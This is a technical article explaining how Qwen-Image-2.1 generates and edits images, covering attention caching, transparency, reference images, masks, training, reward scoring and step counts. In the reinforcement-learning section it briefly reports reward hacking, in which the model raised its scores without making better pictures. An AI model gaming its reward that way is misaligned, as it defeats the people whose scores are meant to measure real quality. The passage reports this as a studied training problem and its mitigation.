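Reusing the conditions is easy in older models such as Stable Diffusion XL, which keep the prompt outside the main network. The picture's tokens attend to the text through cross-attention, where the queries come from the picture and the keys and values come from the text encoder's vectors. The text never attends to the picture, so a program can compute the text's keys and values once and reuse them.

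Joint attention, used in the first Qwen-Image, lets text and image tokens change each other in every layer, so the text can't be computed once and reused as it can with cross-attention. Mixed-granularity attention combines features of both. The inputs still pass through all 32 layers, where the instruction tokens can attend to the input images, but only in the first step. In later steps, the output tokens use the inputs much as they would use text in cross-attention.

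EasyControl, a 2025 method for adding image conditions to FLUX.1, had already combined a one-way attention rule with a KV cache. Qwen-Image-2.1 applies the same principle to text and several images in one general-purpose model.

Programmers have also proposed caching input images in the older Qwen-Image generator, which Qwen trained with attention in both directions. The stored keys are only approximate in that model because the inputs attend to the output, which changes at every step. Keys computed at the first step are especially poor because the output is still pure noise. Recomputing the inputs at 4 of the 40 steps could limit the error and would still reduce the tokens in the example by a factor of 2.8. Training a model with a mask that stops the inputs from attending to the output avoids the error entirely.

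*Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Swift-Image, a close relative of 2.1 that saves work in other ways. The model has 6 billion parameters, a single stream and the same type of condition encoder, Qwen3-VL-8B. It joins the conditions and the image latents into one sequence, and a modulation network shared by all layers supplies factors that depend on the time step. The description of its layers does not mention a mask that shields the inputs or a fixed time step for them.

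Swift-Image instead runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, which made it about 10% faster with little difference in quality. It also leaves out the encoder's vectors for the input images, as Qwen-Image-2.0 does, because Hu and colleagues found that they made the sequence longer without measurably improving the results. Parallel layers can be combined with a cache. They speed up every request, including those with only a text prompt, while a cache helps only with input images but can save far more when there are many.

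### What the inputs can no longer do

With full attention, an input picture's vectors can change to suit the output. Early in denoising, when the model is still working out the layout, the vectors for a reference photograph of a dog could emphasise its shape and pose, and later the texture of its fur. With a cache, the same vectors are used at all 40 steps, so they need to contain everything that any step might require.

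The loss is only partial. The cache fixes the input tokens' keys and values, but the output's queries still change at every step, so an output cell can attend strongly to one part of the reference early on and to another part later. Different heads can also pick out different information from the same token.

Because of the token order, an input picture's vectors can't use information from the instruction, so they are the same whether the user wants to change the bicycle or the wall. The instruction tokens and output tokens have to connect the instruction to the right part of the picture. The condition encoder makes this easier because its vectors for the words can already contain information about the picture.

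Limiting each text token to earlier words probably does little harm, since Qwen3-VL already encodes text that way. But a generator with full attention could have fixed one weakness of such an encoder. In "a bicycle by a wall, and the bicycle should be red", the first "bicycle" comes before "red", so its vector can't include the colour. Full attention would let the generator add the colour to that vector. Under the mask, only the vectors of later words can include it, though the output image can still draw on all the words.

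Full attention also gives the model more computation, some of which may improve the output picture. In the ten-picture example, recomputing the inputs means processing almost 1.6 million additional tokens. In Swift-Image, extra condition vectors brought no measurable gain, which suggests that many input tokens are redundant. But this is weak evidence about the mask, because leaving out one set of vectors is different from preventing the remaining ones from changing.

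Any harm would be easiest to notice in requests that require comparing several pictures, such as "put the hat from picture 2 on the person in picture 1, and match the lighting of picture 3". If later pictures can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, the person's vectors are computed without information about the hat. The upload order could then affect the result, even if the picture numbers in the instruction are changed to match. Users can test for this by giving 2.1 the same pictures in several orders, with multiple seeds for each order to distinguish its effect from random variation.

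## Transparent images, reference images and local edits

Qwen-Image-2.1 can also produce images with transparency, which an ordinary image has nowhere to store. heise online (2026) mentioned this function in its headline.

### The alpha channel

An RGBA image has a fourth number for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This number, alpha, records how opaque the pixel is, from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. To show the image over a background, a program computes each colour value as

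$$C = \alpha F + (1-\alpha)B$$

where $F$ is the pixel's own colour, $B$ is the background's colour and $C$ is the colour on the screen.

If a red bicycle's frame covers 60% of a pixel at its edge, that pixel might have the colour (200, 30, 30) and an alpha of 0.6. Over a white wall (255, 255, 255), its red value becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 255 = 222, and its green and blue values become 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 255 = 120, which gives a pale red. Over a dark blue background (20, 40, 90), the same pixel becomes (128, 34, 54), a much darker colour.

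A picture of the bicycle on plain white is therefore a poor substitute for a transparent image. If a designer cuts the bicycle out and pastes it onto dark blue, the edge pixels stay at (222, 120, 120) and the frame gets a pale fringe. Hair, glass and smoke consist largely of such mixed pixels.

Recovering alpha from a finished photograph is hard because each pixel gives only the three values of $C$, while the formula has seven unknowns: alpha, three values of $F$ and three of $B$. Even when the background is known to be pure white, four unknowns remain. Software has to estimate them from what hair or glass usually looks like. A model that generates alpha together with the colours avoids this problem for new pictures, but it still has to estimate alpha when it extracts something from a photograph.

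### How Qwen-Image-Layered made layers

Qwen first offered transparency in a separate model. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) describes a system that splits an ordinary image into several RGBA layers, which reproduce the image when stacked. For example, it might split a poster into a background, a figure and a headline. To reassemble the poster, a program applies the compositing formula once for each layer, starting from the back and using the result so far as $B$.

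The user chooses the number of layers. SGLang is a program that runs models on servers, and in an example from its *Qwen Image Edit* instructions, a request for four layers returns four PNG files. ComfyUI gives 3, 4 and 8 layers as possible choices, and users can also split a layer again, for instance to separate a figure from its hat.

Qwen first had to change the VAE so that it could handle both ordinary and transparent images. Some earlier systems used one VAE for the ordinary input and another for the transparent outputs, so the generator had to translate between two kinds of latent while also separating the picture into layers. According to a summary of *Qwen-Image-Layered*, the team widened the first layer of the Qwen-Image encoder and the last layer of the decoder from three channels to four. The fourth channel is alpha, which is set to 1 everywhere for an ordinary picture.

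Adding an alpha channel to the VAE must not worsen its handling of ordinary pictures. One way to ensure this is to set the encoder's new weights to zero, so that it ignores alpha at first, and to make the decoder's alpha output start at 1, which means fully opaque. Before training on transparent images begins, the new VAE then returns ordinary pictures exactly as the old one did.

The latent doesn't need to grow to hold an alpha channel. A 256×256 RGBA image has 262,144 numbers, and the first Qwen-Image's VAE compresses them to 16,384, a sixteenth as many, compared with a twelfth for an RGB image. Alpha is easy to compress in most places because large areas are entirely 0 or entirely 1, but around fine hair it has to share the latent's capacity with the colours. The VAE in *Wan-Alpha*, which generates transparent video, also encodes alpha into the latent space of ordinary colour images. Both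 designs are attractive because a generator trained on ordinary images can keep its input and output sizes, and therefore most of what it has learned.

The Layered generator denoises all the layers together, in one sequence that also contains the latent of the input picture. A third position coordinate distinguishes the layers. If the picture shows a figure in front of a wall, for example, attention lets the background layer use information from the figure's layer to continue the wall behind the figure. Unlike cutting out the figure, this requires the model to invent the part of the wall that the input picture doesn't show.

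Generating the layers together takes a lot of compute. With four layers and the input, the sequence is five pictures long, so attention compares 25 times as many pairs as it would for one picture.

Photographs don't come in layers, so the team extracted layers for training from Photoshop documents, where designers keep the parts of a design separate. It removed duplicates, merged layers and labelled the results. The team then trained the model on four tasks in order: generating ordinary images from text, generating transparent images from text, generating several layers from text, and splitting an image into several layers.

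According to Qwen, editing one layer leaves the other content unchanged. The compositing formula supports this, since $C$ equals $B$ and the pixel can't change wherever the edited layer has an alpha of 0 both before and after the edit. However, splitting the picture into layers regenerates all of it, so the stacked layers may differ slightly from the original even before any edit.

### Transparency in the general model

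Qwen-Image-2.1 uses the same model for transparent images and ordinary ones. The user asks for transparency in the prompt, for example with "a red bicycle on a transparent background", and gets a single RGBA image. Unsloth's download page has separate instructions for transparent images, and Qwen's showcase pictures for the Turbo version include some.

Qwen most likely widened 2.1's VAE as it did Layered's. Every output would then have four channels, and an ordinary photograph would have an alpha of 1 throughout. Since the latent would include alpha, the generator could produce it by denoising, and the words "transparent background" in a prompt would affect alpha as "red" affects colour.

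The alternative would be to keep a three-channel VAE and train an additional decoder that predicts alpha from the latent. That would be enough for generating transparent images, but 2.1 can also edit them, so it needs some way to take alpha as input too. The number of input channels in the VAE's first layer would show which design it uses.

When the prompt controls transparency, the model can fail to follow it, as with any other request. Image models sometimes paint a white background instead, or the grey-and-white checkerboard that many programs display behind transparent areas. A painted checkerboard looks like real transparency, but placing the picture over a bright colour reveals the difference. Users also need to save the result as a PNG or in another format that keeps the alpha channel, because JPEG discards it.

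The same function can extract a subject from a photograph. Given an instruction such as "extract the dog", the model returns an RGBA image in which everything except the dog is transparent. But the model redraws the dog instead of cutting it out, so its markings or collar tag may change. If the dog's position and size haven't changed, the user can restore the original pixels inside the outline by applying the result's alpha channel to the original photograph. Along the edges, the generated colours are usually better, because the original pixels there contain some of the background colour, such as green from a lawn.

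The model can also change the text in a transparent layer. Suppose the bakery's poster has its headline, "Summer Sale", on its own transparent layer. The owner gives 2.1 that layer and asks for "Winter Sale". The model returns a transparent layer with the new words, and the owner places it over the unchanged background. If the poster were a single flat image, the model would also have to repaint the background behind the letters.

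Layered still has an advantage for separating a whole poster into its elements. A user could extract them with 2.1 one request at a time, but each extraction would be independent of the others, so the same hand might appear in two cut-outs or in neither.

### Telling ten reference images apart

The user can supply up to ten reference images with an instruction, and the model returns one new image. Unsloth's app, which at first supported only text prompts, now supports this too. Qwen's editing model of September 2025, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, worked best with one to three images. Unsloth gives a limit of 16 for a rival model, MiniMax-H3-Image.

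For the model to follow an instruction such as "put the hat from picture 2 on the person in picture 1", both its condition encoder and its generator need information about which picture is which. The software for Qwen's later 2025 editing models numbers the pictures in the order the user supplied them and puts a label such as "Picture 2:" before each one in the encoder's input. The encoder's vectors for the words "picture 2" in the instruction can then reflect the right image.

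The labels don't appear in the latents that the generator receives, so it distinguishes the pictures by the third position coordinate, which is 0 for the output, 1 for the first input, 2 for the second and so on. Qwen-Image-2.1 has to solve the same two problems and probably does so in a similar way.

One of Qwen's examples for 2.1 combines six portraits into a group photograph. The model has to give everyone the same lighting and invent bodies and poses that the portraits may not show, while keeping all six faces recognisable. Each face in the output should draw on just one portrait. If the cells of a face attend to two people who look alike, the result can be a mixture of both. An instruction that gives each person a place, such as "the woman from picture 3 stands on the far left", makes it easier to match each face to the right portrait.

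The size of the faces is another difficulty. In a photograph 2,048 pixels wide, six people side by side have about 340 pixels each, and a face might be 150 pixels wide. That is about nine tokens across if a token covers 16 by 16 pixels, and fewer than five if it covers 32 by 32. The reference portrait may show the same face several times wider, so even a model that copied perfectly would have to leave out much of what makes the person recognisable.

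Qwen's other example furnishes a room with ten items, each taken from a separate picture. Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026), an article in Tom's Hardware, shows a living room made from various references. Small errors matter less here because people are much less likely to notice a slightly altered armchair than a slightly altered face.

Proportions are harder because a table lamp and a sofa may both fill the frame in product photographs, so the pictures alone don't show which is larger. The model has to rely on the objects' usual sizes, and it will get an unusually low table or narrow sofa wrong unless the user gives the dimensions or compares the items in words. A furniture shop would have to check the proportions before showing the picture to customers.

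Qwen selected both examples, so they don't show how often the model leaves out an item or merges two. Users can check for these errors, at least with furniture, by counting the pieces.

### Marking the place to edit

Users can mark the part of an image they want 2.1 to edit, which is easier than describing a place such as the third window from the left on the second floor. DoNews' *千问上线Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro与Turbo API* (2026) reports that the paid Pro and Turbo services, which opened to developers on 11 October, also accept circled and painted regions. The article adds that this control makes edits to portraits and products much more consistent, but it gives no measurements and carries a notice that an AI model wrote it.

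| Method | What the user supplies | What the mark hides | Works well for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured circle | the picture with a ring drawn on it | only a thin line | choosing one of several similar objects |
| Painted mark | the picture with an area painted over | whatever is under the paint | removing or replacing an object |
| Separate mask | the untouched picture and a second image that shows the area | nothing | changing an object but keeping its details |

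If the user marks objects with coloured circles, the instruction can refer to the colours, as in "remove the person in the red circle and make the car in the blue circle green". The model has to recognise that the circles aren't part of the scene and leave them out of the result. It also has to work out which object the user meant, since a circle around a person usually includes some of the background.

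Painting over an area shows its shape more precisely, but it can erase details the model needs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the folds of a shirt have brightness values of 180 and 120. Opaque paint gives both the same colour, which erases the fold. By the compositing formula, paint with an alpha of 0.5 halves the difference from 60 to 30. Losing detail doesn't matter if the user wants to remove the person wearing the shirt, but the folds, buttons and any lettering must stay visible if the user wants the same shirt in green.

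A separate mask avoids this by leaving the photograph intact. The mask is an image of the same size, usually white where the edit should happen and black elsewhere. The model's input then includes both the old shirt and the exact region to change.

If the generator receives the mask only as another input picture, it can still change pixels outside the white area, because it draws the whole output from noise. Inpainting restricts changes to the masked area. Stable Diffusion Art's *Qwen Image Edit Inpaint* explains how to inpaint with the older Qwen-Image-Edit in ComfyUI. The user opens the photograph in a mask editor, paints over the area to change, saves the mask, writes a prompt and runs the program. The paint only defines the mask and is not added to the photograph.

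A common form of inpainting then overwrites everything outside the mask after each denoising step. If $M$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and $x$ is the latent of the original picture, the new latent is

$$x_t' = M\,x_t + (1-M)\,\big[(1-t)\,x + t\cdot\text{noise}\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the original with as much noise as the current step requires. The generator can therefore fit the new shirt to the real arms and collar around it, but any changes it makes to the arms and collar are lost when they are next overwritten. The mask can't follow an outline exactly, because each latent cell covers at least 8 by 8 pixels in Qwen's models. The decoder also redraws the protected area, so fine detail there may change slightly.

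Unsloth's app also has a Transform function, which users could confuse with editing. A Transform prompt describes the whole picture the user wants, while an edit prompt describes only the change. Programs usually do this kind of transformation by adding noise to the old picture, perhaps up to $t=0.6$, and denoising it from there. This works well for turning a photograph into a watercolour but badly for changing one shirt, because any part of the picture can change.

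### When an edit changes too much

Users of Qwen's 2025 editing models often found that a small edit also moved or enlarged the whole picture by a few pixels, or made a person look like someone else. When Qwen released Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, it listed reduced image drift and more consistent characters first among the improvements over version 2509. Qwen-Image-2.1 has a different generator than those models and probably a different VAE, so such errors may be more or less frequent in it.

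Resizing can cause a shift even if the generator makes no mistake. The width and height of an image in Qwen-Image-2.1 should be divisible by 32. For a photograph of 1500×1000 pixels, the nearest such size is 1504×992. If the program scales the photograph to that size, its lower edge moves up by 8 pixels and the middle by 4. Anyone who lays the result over the original will see double outlines.

Cropping the photograph to 1472×992 before uploading it avoids any stretching. So does adding a border that brings it to 1504×1024 and removing the border afterwards.

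Small faces tend to change during edits, for the same reason as in the group photograph. A user can crop and enlarge the area around the person, edit it, and put the result back at its original size. This gives the face many more tokens during the edit. A close-up as a second reference or an instruction to keep the face unchanged may also help, but neither guarantees that it will stay the same.

For changes outside the intended area, the most dependable fix is to combine the two pictures afterwards. With $E$ for the edited picture and $O$ for the original, the compositing formula becomes

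$$C = M E + (1-M)\,O$$

Where $M$ is 0, the final picture keeps exactly the original pixels, without the small losses from the VAE. Letting $M$ fall gradually from 1 to 0 over about 20 pixels hides the join. The two pictures must line up first, since a shift of 4 pixels would visibly break every line that crosses the edge of the mask.

The mask also has to cover everything that should change. If the user adds a lamp, its light should fall on the table and the wall, but a mask drawn tightly around the lamp would remove that light. This method doesn't work for edits that affect the whole picture, such as turning day into night.

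A user can keep errors from adding up over a series of edits by requesting all the changes to the original photograph in one instruction. If the model can't handle them all at once, the user can make each edit separately on the original and combine the edited regions with masks, as long as the regions don't overlap.

Subtracting the original image from the edited one shows what went wrong. Outside the edited region, the difference should be almost black. If the outlines of objects appear across the picture, the image has shifted or changed size. An even tint means the colours have changed, and isolated bright patches mean the model has redrawn something it should have left alone.

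## How one model is trained to generate and to edit

Alibaba has published very little about how it trained Qwen-Image-2.1. It doesn't seem to have released a technical report, and neither Qwen's page for the Turbo version nor Unsloth's page for 2.1 has a section on training.

Qwen has described the whole training process for 2.0. The process for 2.1 was probably similar, given the short time between the two. It can't have been identical, because 2.1 must have been trained on transparent images, which the Qwen team doesn't mention among its data for 2.0.

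### From small pictures to large ones

A single training run can cover both generation and editing because the generator predicts a velocity for each and only the condition differs. One batch can therefore mix captioned images and editing examples.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* gives these settings:

| | Pre-training | Continual pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 |
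| Picture size in pixels | 256, 512 | 512, 1024, 2048 | 512, 1024, 2048 |
| Examples per step | 32,000 or 16,000 | 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 | 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 |
| Generation to editing | 9 to 1 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

Counting repeats, pre-training used 11 to 22 billion examples and fine-tuning used at most 160 million. Most of what the model can draw therefore comes from pre-training, while fine-tuning mainly improves how the pictures look.

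Training starts on small images because they take less compute. A 256-pixel square has a 64th as many tokens as a 2048-pixel one, but it shows enough for the model to learn, for example, that a bicycle has two wheels. The team halves the number of examples per step each time the side of the image doubles, but a step at 2048 pixels still processes about eight times as many tokens as one at 256.

A model can't learn some things from small pictures. A page of fine print, for example, is illegible at 256 pixels, so its caption would include letters that the picture doesn't show. Hu and colleagues, who trained the 6-billion-parameter Swift-Image, recommend adding dense text and complicated layouts as the resolution rises, because otherwise the extra computation mostly repeats earlier training. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes a similar order for teaching the first Qwen-Image to render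 text, starting with pictures without text and working up to whole paragraphs.

The share of editing examples grows because editing depends on skills the model learns from generation. For example, it has to be able to draw a hat before it can add one to a picture of a cat. Larger images are also better for teaching editing, since a 256-pixel image has little fine detail to preserve. The Qwen team gives a simpler reason for the 7-to-3 mixture, saying it strengthens editing while keeping generation strong.

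The share of editing examples triples from pre-training to continual pre-training, but their number probably didn't rise. At the stated ratios, pre-training contained 1.1 to 2.2 billion editing examples, and continual pre-training contained 0.3 to 1.2 billion.

The 9-to-1 ratio did not hold throughout pre-training. The team started with generation alone at 256 pixels, then added edits at the same size, and then moved to 512 pixels. So the ratio is either an average over the whole stage or the mixture after the team added edits.

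Swift-Image began training on edits later than Qwen did, after training on generation at 512 pixels, because Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid changing the picture size and the task at the same time. Their schedule otherwise resembles Qwen's, with 500,000, 200,000 and 10,000 steps and a ratio that goes from 7:1 to 7:3. They used smaller batches, however, so their pre-training covered only about 4 billion examples. The main training took 243,000 GPU hours, or about ten days on 1,000 GPUs.

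### Captions and edit pairs

A generator can only learn to follow words that appear in its training captions. If every picture of a bicycle had the caption "bicycle", the model would have no reason to connect "red" with the paint. The Qwen team therefore wrote prompting schemes for four kinds of caption:

| Caption | What it describes | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| General | objects, setting, positions and any text, in several languages and lengths | a street photograph |
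| Text | the wording and layout of text-heavy pictures | a presentation slide |
| Knowledge | background information that the picture doesn't show | the name and history of a tower |
| Structured | entities, their attributes and the relations between them | a flowchart |

The last kind is useful for flowcharts, for example. A sentence such as "a diagram with six boxes and several arrows" leaves out which box leads to which. A list of the connections includes this, so the arrows the generator draws can be right or wrong.

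Edit pairs are harder to collect than captioned pictures, because the two pictures should differ only where the instruction requires. For edits to a single picture, the team's pairs include changed attributes, new backgrounds, style changes, corrected text and restored photographs. Examples with several input pictures cover tasks such as keeping a person recognisable in a new scene or merging objects from separate photographs.

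At the start, eight filters cleaned the captioned pictures. They removed or corrected:

- damaged files, pictures that were too small, and duplicates
- sexual or otherwise unsuitable content
- pictures that were the wrong way up
- pictures with unusually little or unusually much information, such as a blank page or pure static
- pictures that didn't match their captions, according to CLIP, a network that scores how well text fits an image
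- captions of unsuitable length

The Qwen team added filters for beauty, image quality and compression damage only when it moved to 1024 pixels. This order makes sense, Hu and colleagues explain, because an ugly photograph of a rare instrument still teaches the model what the instrument looks like. If the photograph is blurry and the caption mentions it, the model learns blur as something it can leave out. Filtering for beauty also narrows the range of subjects, so Hu and colleagues rebalanced the categories whenever they raised the quality. The Qwen team applied a filter for imbalance before fine-tuning.

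### What happens to the failures

After training, the team uses standard tests, targeted searches and user feedback to find requests that the model gets wrong. An automatic system then judges the likely cause of each failure and sends the failure to one of three places.

If the model can't draw a hurdy-gurdy, for example, the system searches the training data for similar pictures. If it finds too few, it collects more for the next training round, and people review the new material, which is the only manual step. If the model can draw the instrument but makes the wood look like plastic, the system adjusts the scoring used in reinforcement learning. If the model can draw the instrument realistically but misinterprets a vague request, the system corrects the prompt enhancer.

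The hard part is finding the right cause. A misspelled sign could come from too few examples of that script, a reward that doesn't measure spelling, or a prompt that didn't specify the wording. Collecting more pictures would help only in the first case. The Qwen team doesn't say how often its system identifies the right cause or how much the loop improved the model.

### Scoring pictures

A model that predicts velocities well can still make pictures that people don't like, so the last part of training uses scores. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team did this for Qwen-Image-2.0. The team trained several reward models, which are networks that give a picture a numerical score.

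For generation, one reward model scores how well the picture matches the prompt, another scores its beauty and texture, and a third scores portraits. The first gives some requirements priority over others, so if a prompt specifies three cats and the picture has two, the score stays low however good the colours and poses are.

Editing needs different judges from generation. One receives the original picture, the instruction and the edited picture, and checks whether the requested change was made. Qwen's language models were poor at detecting slight changes to a face, so the team added a separate network that compares faces.

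Most of these judges are Qwen vision-language models that rate pictures from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the five ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, a judge that assigns 10% to a rating of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5 returns a score of 4.2.

The team also tried training a judge on pairs, where people had only marked the better of two pictures. The judge trained on individual ratings led to better pictures, probably because marking the better of two doesn't show whether both are excellent or both are poor. The published comparison is a few side-by-side examples, so the size of the advantage is hard to estimate.

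### How GRPO compares a group

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model make several pictures for the same request and compares them with each other. For picture $i$ and reward model $k$, the program subtracts the group's mean score $\mu_k$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and adds the results with weights $w_k$:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

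$A_i$ is the picture's advantage. In this invented example, four edits put reading glasses on a man, and the two rewards have equal weight:

| Edit | Instruction score (1 to 5) | Face similarity (0 to 1) | Sum of raw scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.32 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | −0.32 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.07 |

The instruction scores vary over a much wider range, so adding the raw scores would make D the winner even though it changed the man's face the most. After normalisation, both rewards count equally and B wins.

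The program then has to make the model more likely to produce pictures like B. One method, DiffusionNFT, adds noise to each finished picture and compares the velocity $v$ that leads back to it with the velocity $v_{\text{old}}$ that the model predicted before the update. In a simple setting, and for advantages between −1 and 1, its formulas give the new prediction this target:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + A\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$$

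If the model predicts −1.0 for one number and the velocity for B is −1.2, the target is −1.0 + 0.32 × (−0.2) = −1.064, a small move towards B. With the same velocities for C, the target would be −0.936, a small move away from C. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. Hu and colleagues used this method for Swift-Image. Xu and colleagues describe both this method and an older one that adds randomness to each denoising step. They sampled without this randomness, which fits DiffusionNFT better.

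Normalisation exaggerates small differences when all the pictures are about equally good. If four pictures score 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 and 4.2, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73 for a difference that may be chance. Qwen therefore made several pictures for each prompt before training and kept only prompts where the best and worst scores were far enough apart.

A model can also learn to raise its scores without making better pictures, which is known as reward hacking. When the team trained on all 40 denoising steps, reward hacking ruined the pictures within a few rounds. Training on selected steps, mostly early ones that determine the layout, slowed this.

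### Guidance when sampling, but not when training

Guidance makes pictures match the prompt better by combining a prediction with the prompt and one without. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of using it during reinforcement learning:

| Guidance while making the pictures | Guidance in the training objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | training became unstable and the pictures fell apart |
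| no | no | scores rose, but the model lost artistic styles and the likenesses of famous people |
| yes | no | training stayed stable and the model kept its knowledge |

The second result shows how scores can mislead. Before this stage, the model needed guidance to show everything it had learned. Without guidance, the judges scored only weaker pictures, and training improved those while the model gradually lost the rest of what it had learned.

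Training uses guidance only during sampling, so the judges evaluate the best pictures the model can make. The objective leaves guidance out, so training adjusts one prediction instead of two that affect each other, which also takes less compute. The model gradually learns to produce, without guidance, pictures like those it made with guidance.

### Two specialists, then one model

At this stage Qwen trained one copy of the model for generation and another for editing, because improving the model at one task could make it worse at the other. It then merged the two copies through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from teacher models using pictures the student itself produces.

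The student starts from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It denoises a picture from pure noise, and the program saves the latent $x_n$ at each step. The teacher for that task then predicts the velocity at the same points, and training reduces the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_n \big\lVert v_{\text{student}}(x_n)-v_{\text{teacher}}(x_n)\big\rVert^2$$

Training uses the student's own latents because the student's mistakes lead to latents that the teacher would never produce, and the student has to learn to recover from them.

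The teachers use guidance here and the student doesn't, so the student learns to predict the guided velocity directly. If 2.1 was distilled in the same way, that may explain why Unsloth recommends switching guidance off for it in Diffusers, though other training methods can also make guidance unnecessary.

Reinforcement learning and merging raised 2.0's score on Qwen-Image-Bench, Qwen's own test of generation, from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100. Creative generation gained 6.7 points and realism 4.3, while agreement with the prompt gained only 1.6. In public comparisons where people choose between two unlabelled pictures, the model gained 78 rating points for generation and 93 for editing. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the new version about 61% of the time for generation and 63% for editing. The votes are more convincing evidence than the test scores, because Qwen trained both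 the test's automatic judge and the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

### Does learning both tasks together help?

Qwen-Image-2.0 learned both tasks, but it differs from the older specialised models in too many ways to show whether learning them together helped.

The closest thing to a controlled test covers only reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues also trained a single model on both tasks with all the rewards at once. It improved on the starting model, but the model merged from specialists produced sharper pictures, followed prompts better and kept faces more recognisable. They attribute the difference to conflicts between the tasks. They illustrate the comparison with selected pictures and give no scores for the jointly trained model. The merged model also needed two reinforcement learning runs and a distillation, so extra computation may explain some of its advantage.

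Hu and colleagues had the same problem with Swift-Image. When they used reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks, gains in one task tended to come with losses in another. Generation and editing also interfered with each other when they trained a version that needs fewer denoising steps, and the resulting model was worse at both. Generation benefits from variety, while editing has to stay close to the input picture. They also trained specialists and merged them, but their student started from a model that had already been trained with mixed rewards. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes separating the work by applying reinforcement learning to one domain after another.

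These results don't count against joint pre-training, because there the model learns from real examples instead of competing scores. Hu and colleagues found that lettering, objects and styles learned from generation carried over to editing, so they didn't need separate editing data for all of them. That is a good reason to train one model on both tasks, but they base it on their experience building Swift-Image and give no measurement of the effect.

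Hu and colleagues compared many parts of the network under controlled conditions, and two of their results are relevant to the design of 2.1. With the same number of layers, a model with separate text and image weights in its early layers did slightly better than one that shared them throughout, but it needed more parameters. Storing the keys and values of reference images after the first denoising step, much as 2.1 does, made Swift-Image worse and slowed its training. Hu and colleagues give no figures for either result. The storage makes editing faster in 2.1 but may also lower quality somewhat, though Qwen may have found a way to train the model that avoids this.

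Qwen-Image-2.1 compares options for attention, encoders, normalisation and position encoding, among others, but does not compare joint with separate pre-training, so better data could explain as much of the progress as joint training does.

Qwen already has the models it needs to measure part of the effect of combining generation and editing in one model. The results for 2.0 cover the starting model and the merged one, but neither specialist. Comparing the merged model with the generation specialist at generation, and with the editing specialist at editing, would show any loss from putting both skills into one set of weights. It would not show the effect of joint pre-training, because both specialists started from the same jointly trained model.

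## Denoising steps, speed and memory

The time Qwen-Image-2.1 takes to make a picture depends mainly on the number of denoising steps, the number of passes through the generator in each step, and the time for one pass. The condition encoder and the VAE add a roughly fixed amount at the beginning and end. With $S$ steps, $P$ passes per step and $L$ tokens, the total is

$$T \approx T_{\text{fixed}} + S\cdot P\cdot T_{\text{pass}}(L)$$

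$P$ is 1 without guidance and 2 with it, so the step count alone can be misleading. Unsloth's guide recommends 40 steps without guidance for Diffusers. For stable-diffusion.cpp, it lists 20 steps, the program's default, with guidance. Both recipes take 40 passes, so the second isn't twice as fast.

The time for one pass depends on the number of tokens. Each token takes about 14 billion operations, two per weight, and attention adds about 524,000 operations per pair of tokens across all 32 layers. The table shows both token sizes that fit the public information about 2.1.

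| Picture | Pixels per token | Tokens | Operations per pass | Operations in 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024 | 32×32 | 1,024 | 15 trillion | 0.6 quadrillion |
| 1024×1024 | 16×16 | 4,096 | 66 trillion | 2.6 quadrillion |
| 2048×2048 | 32×32 | 4,096 | 66 trillion | 2.6 quadrillion |
| 2048×2048 | 16×16 | 16,384 | 370 trillion | 14.8 quadrillion |

Doubling a picture's width and height takes 4.4 times as much computation with the larger tokens and 5.6 times as much with the smaller ones. Trying out prompts at 1024×1024 first can save a lot of time.

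### Eight steps instead of 40

On 9 October 2026, 19 days after Qwen-Image-2.1, Qwen released Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo. It has the same architecture and number of parameters, 7 billion, and also generates and edits images. According to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026), it needs 8 denoising steps, compared with 40 for the base model.

How many passes this saves depends on whether either model uses guidance:

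| | Turbo without guidance (8 passes) | Turbo with guidance (16 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 without guidance (40 passes) | 5 times fewer | 2.5 times fewer |
| 2.1 with guidance (80 passes) | 10 times fewer | 5 times fewer |

The article doesn't give Turbo's guidance setting, and the loading example on Qwen's page passes only a prompt, which leaves guidance at the pipeline's default. Turbo most likely runs without guidance, because the base model already does in Diffusers, and Hugging Face's example for an eight-step version of the first Qwen-Image also sets the guidance scale to 1.0. The best estimate is therefore the top left figure, a factor of 5.

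*Qwen-Image-Lightning*, the project page for distilled versions of the first Qwen-Image, claims a larger speedup than Turbo's, at 12 times with eight steps and 25 times with four. The first Qwen-Image usually ran 50 steps with guidance, which takes two passes per step, or 100 in total. Cutting those to eight or four passes reduces the number by a factor of 12.5 or 25. Dropping guidance accounts for a factor of two in each case, which Turbo can't repeat if 2.1 didn't use guidance.

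Cutting the number of steps from 40 to 8 also reduces the total time by less than a factor of 5. If a 40-step picture takes 30 seconds, including 2 seconds for the encoder and VAE, Turbo would take 7.6 seconds, which is 3.9 times faster. For an edit with ten reference images of 4,096 tokens each and a cache of their keys and values, the same cut reduces the tokens processed by a factor of 4, because the model still has to process the references once.

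### Why fewer steps require new training

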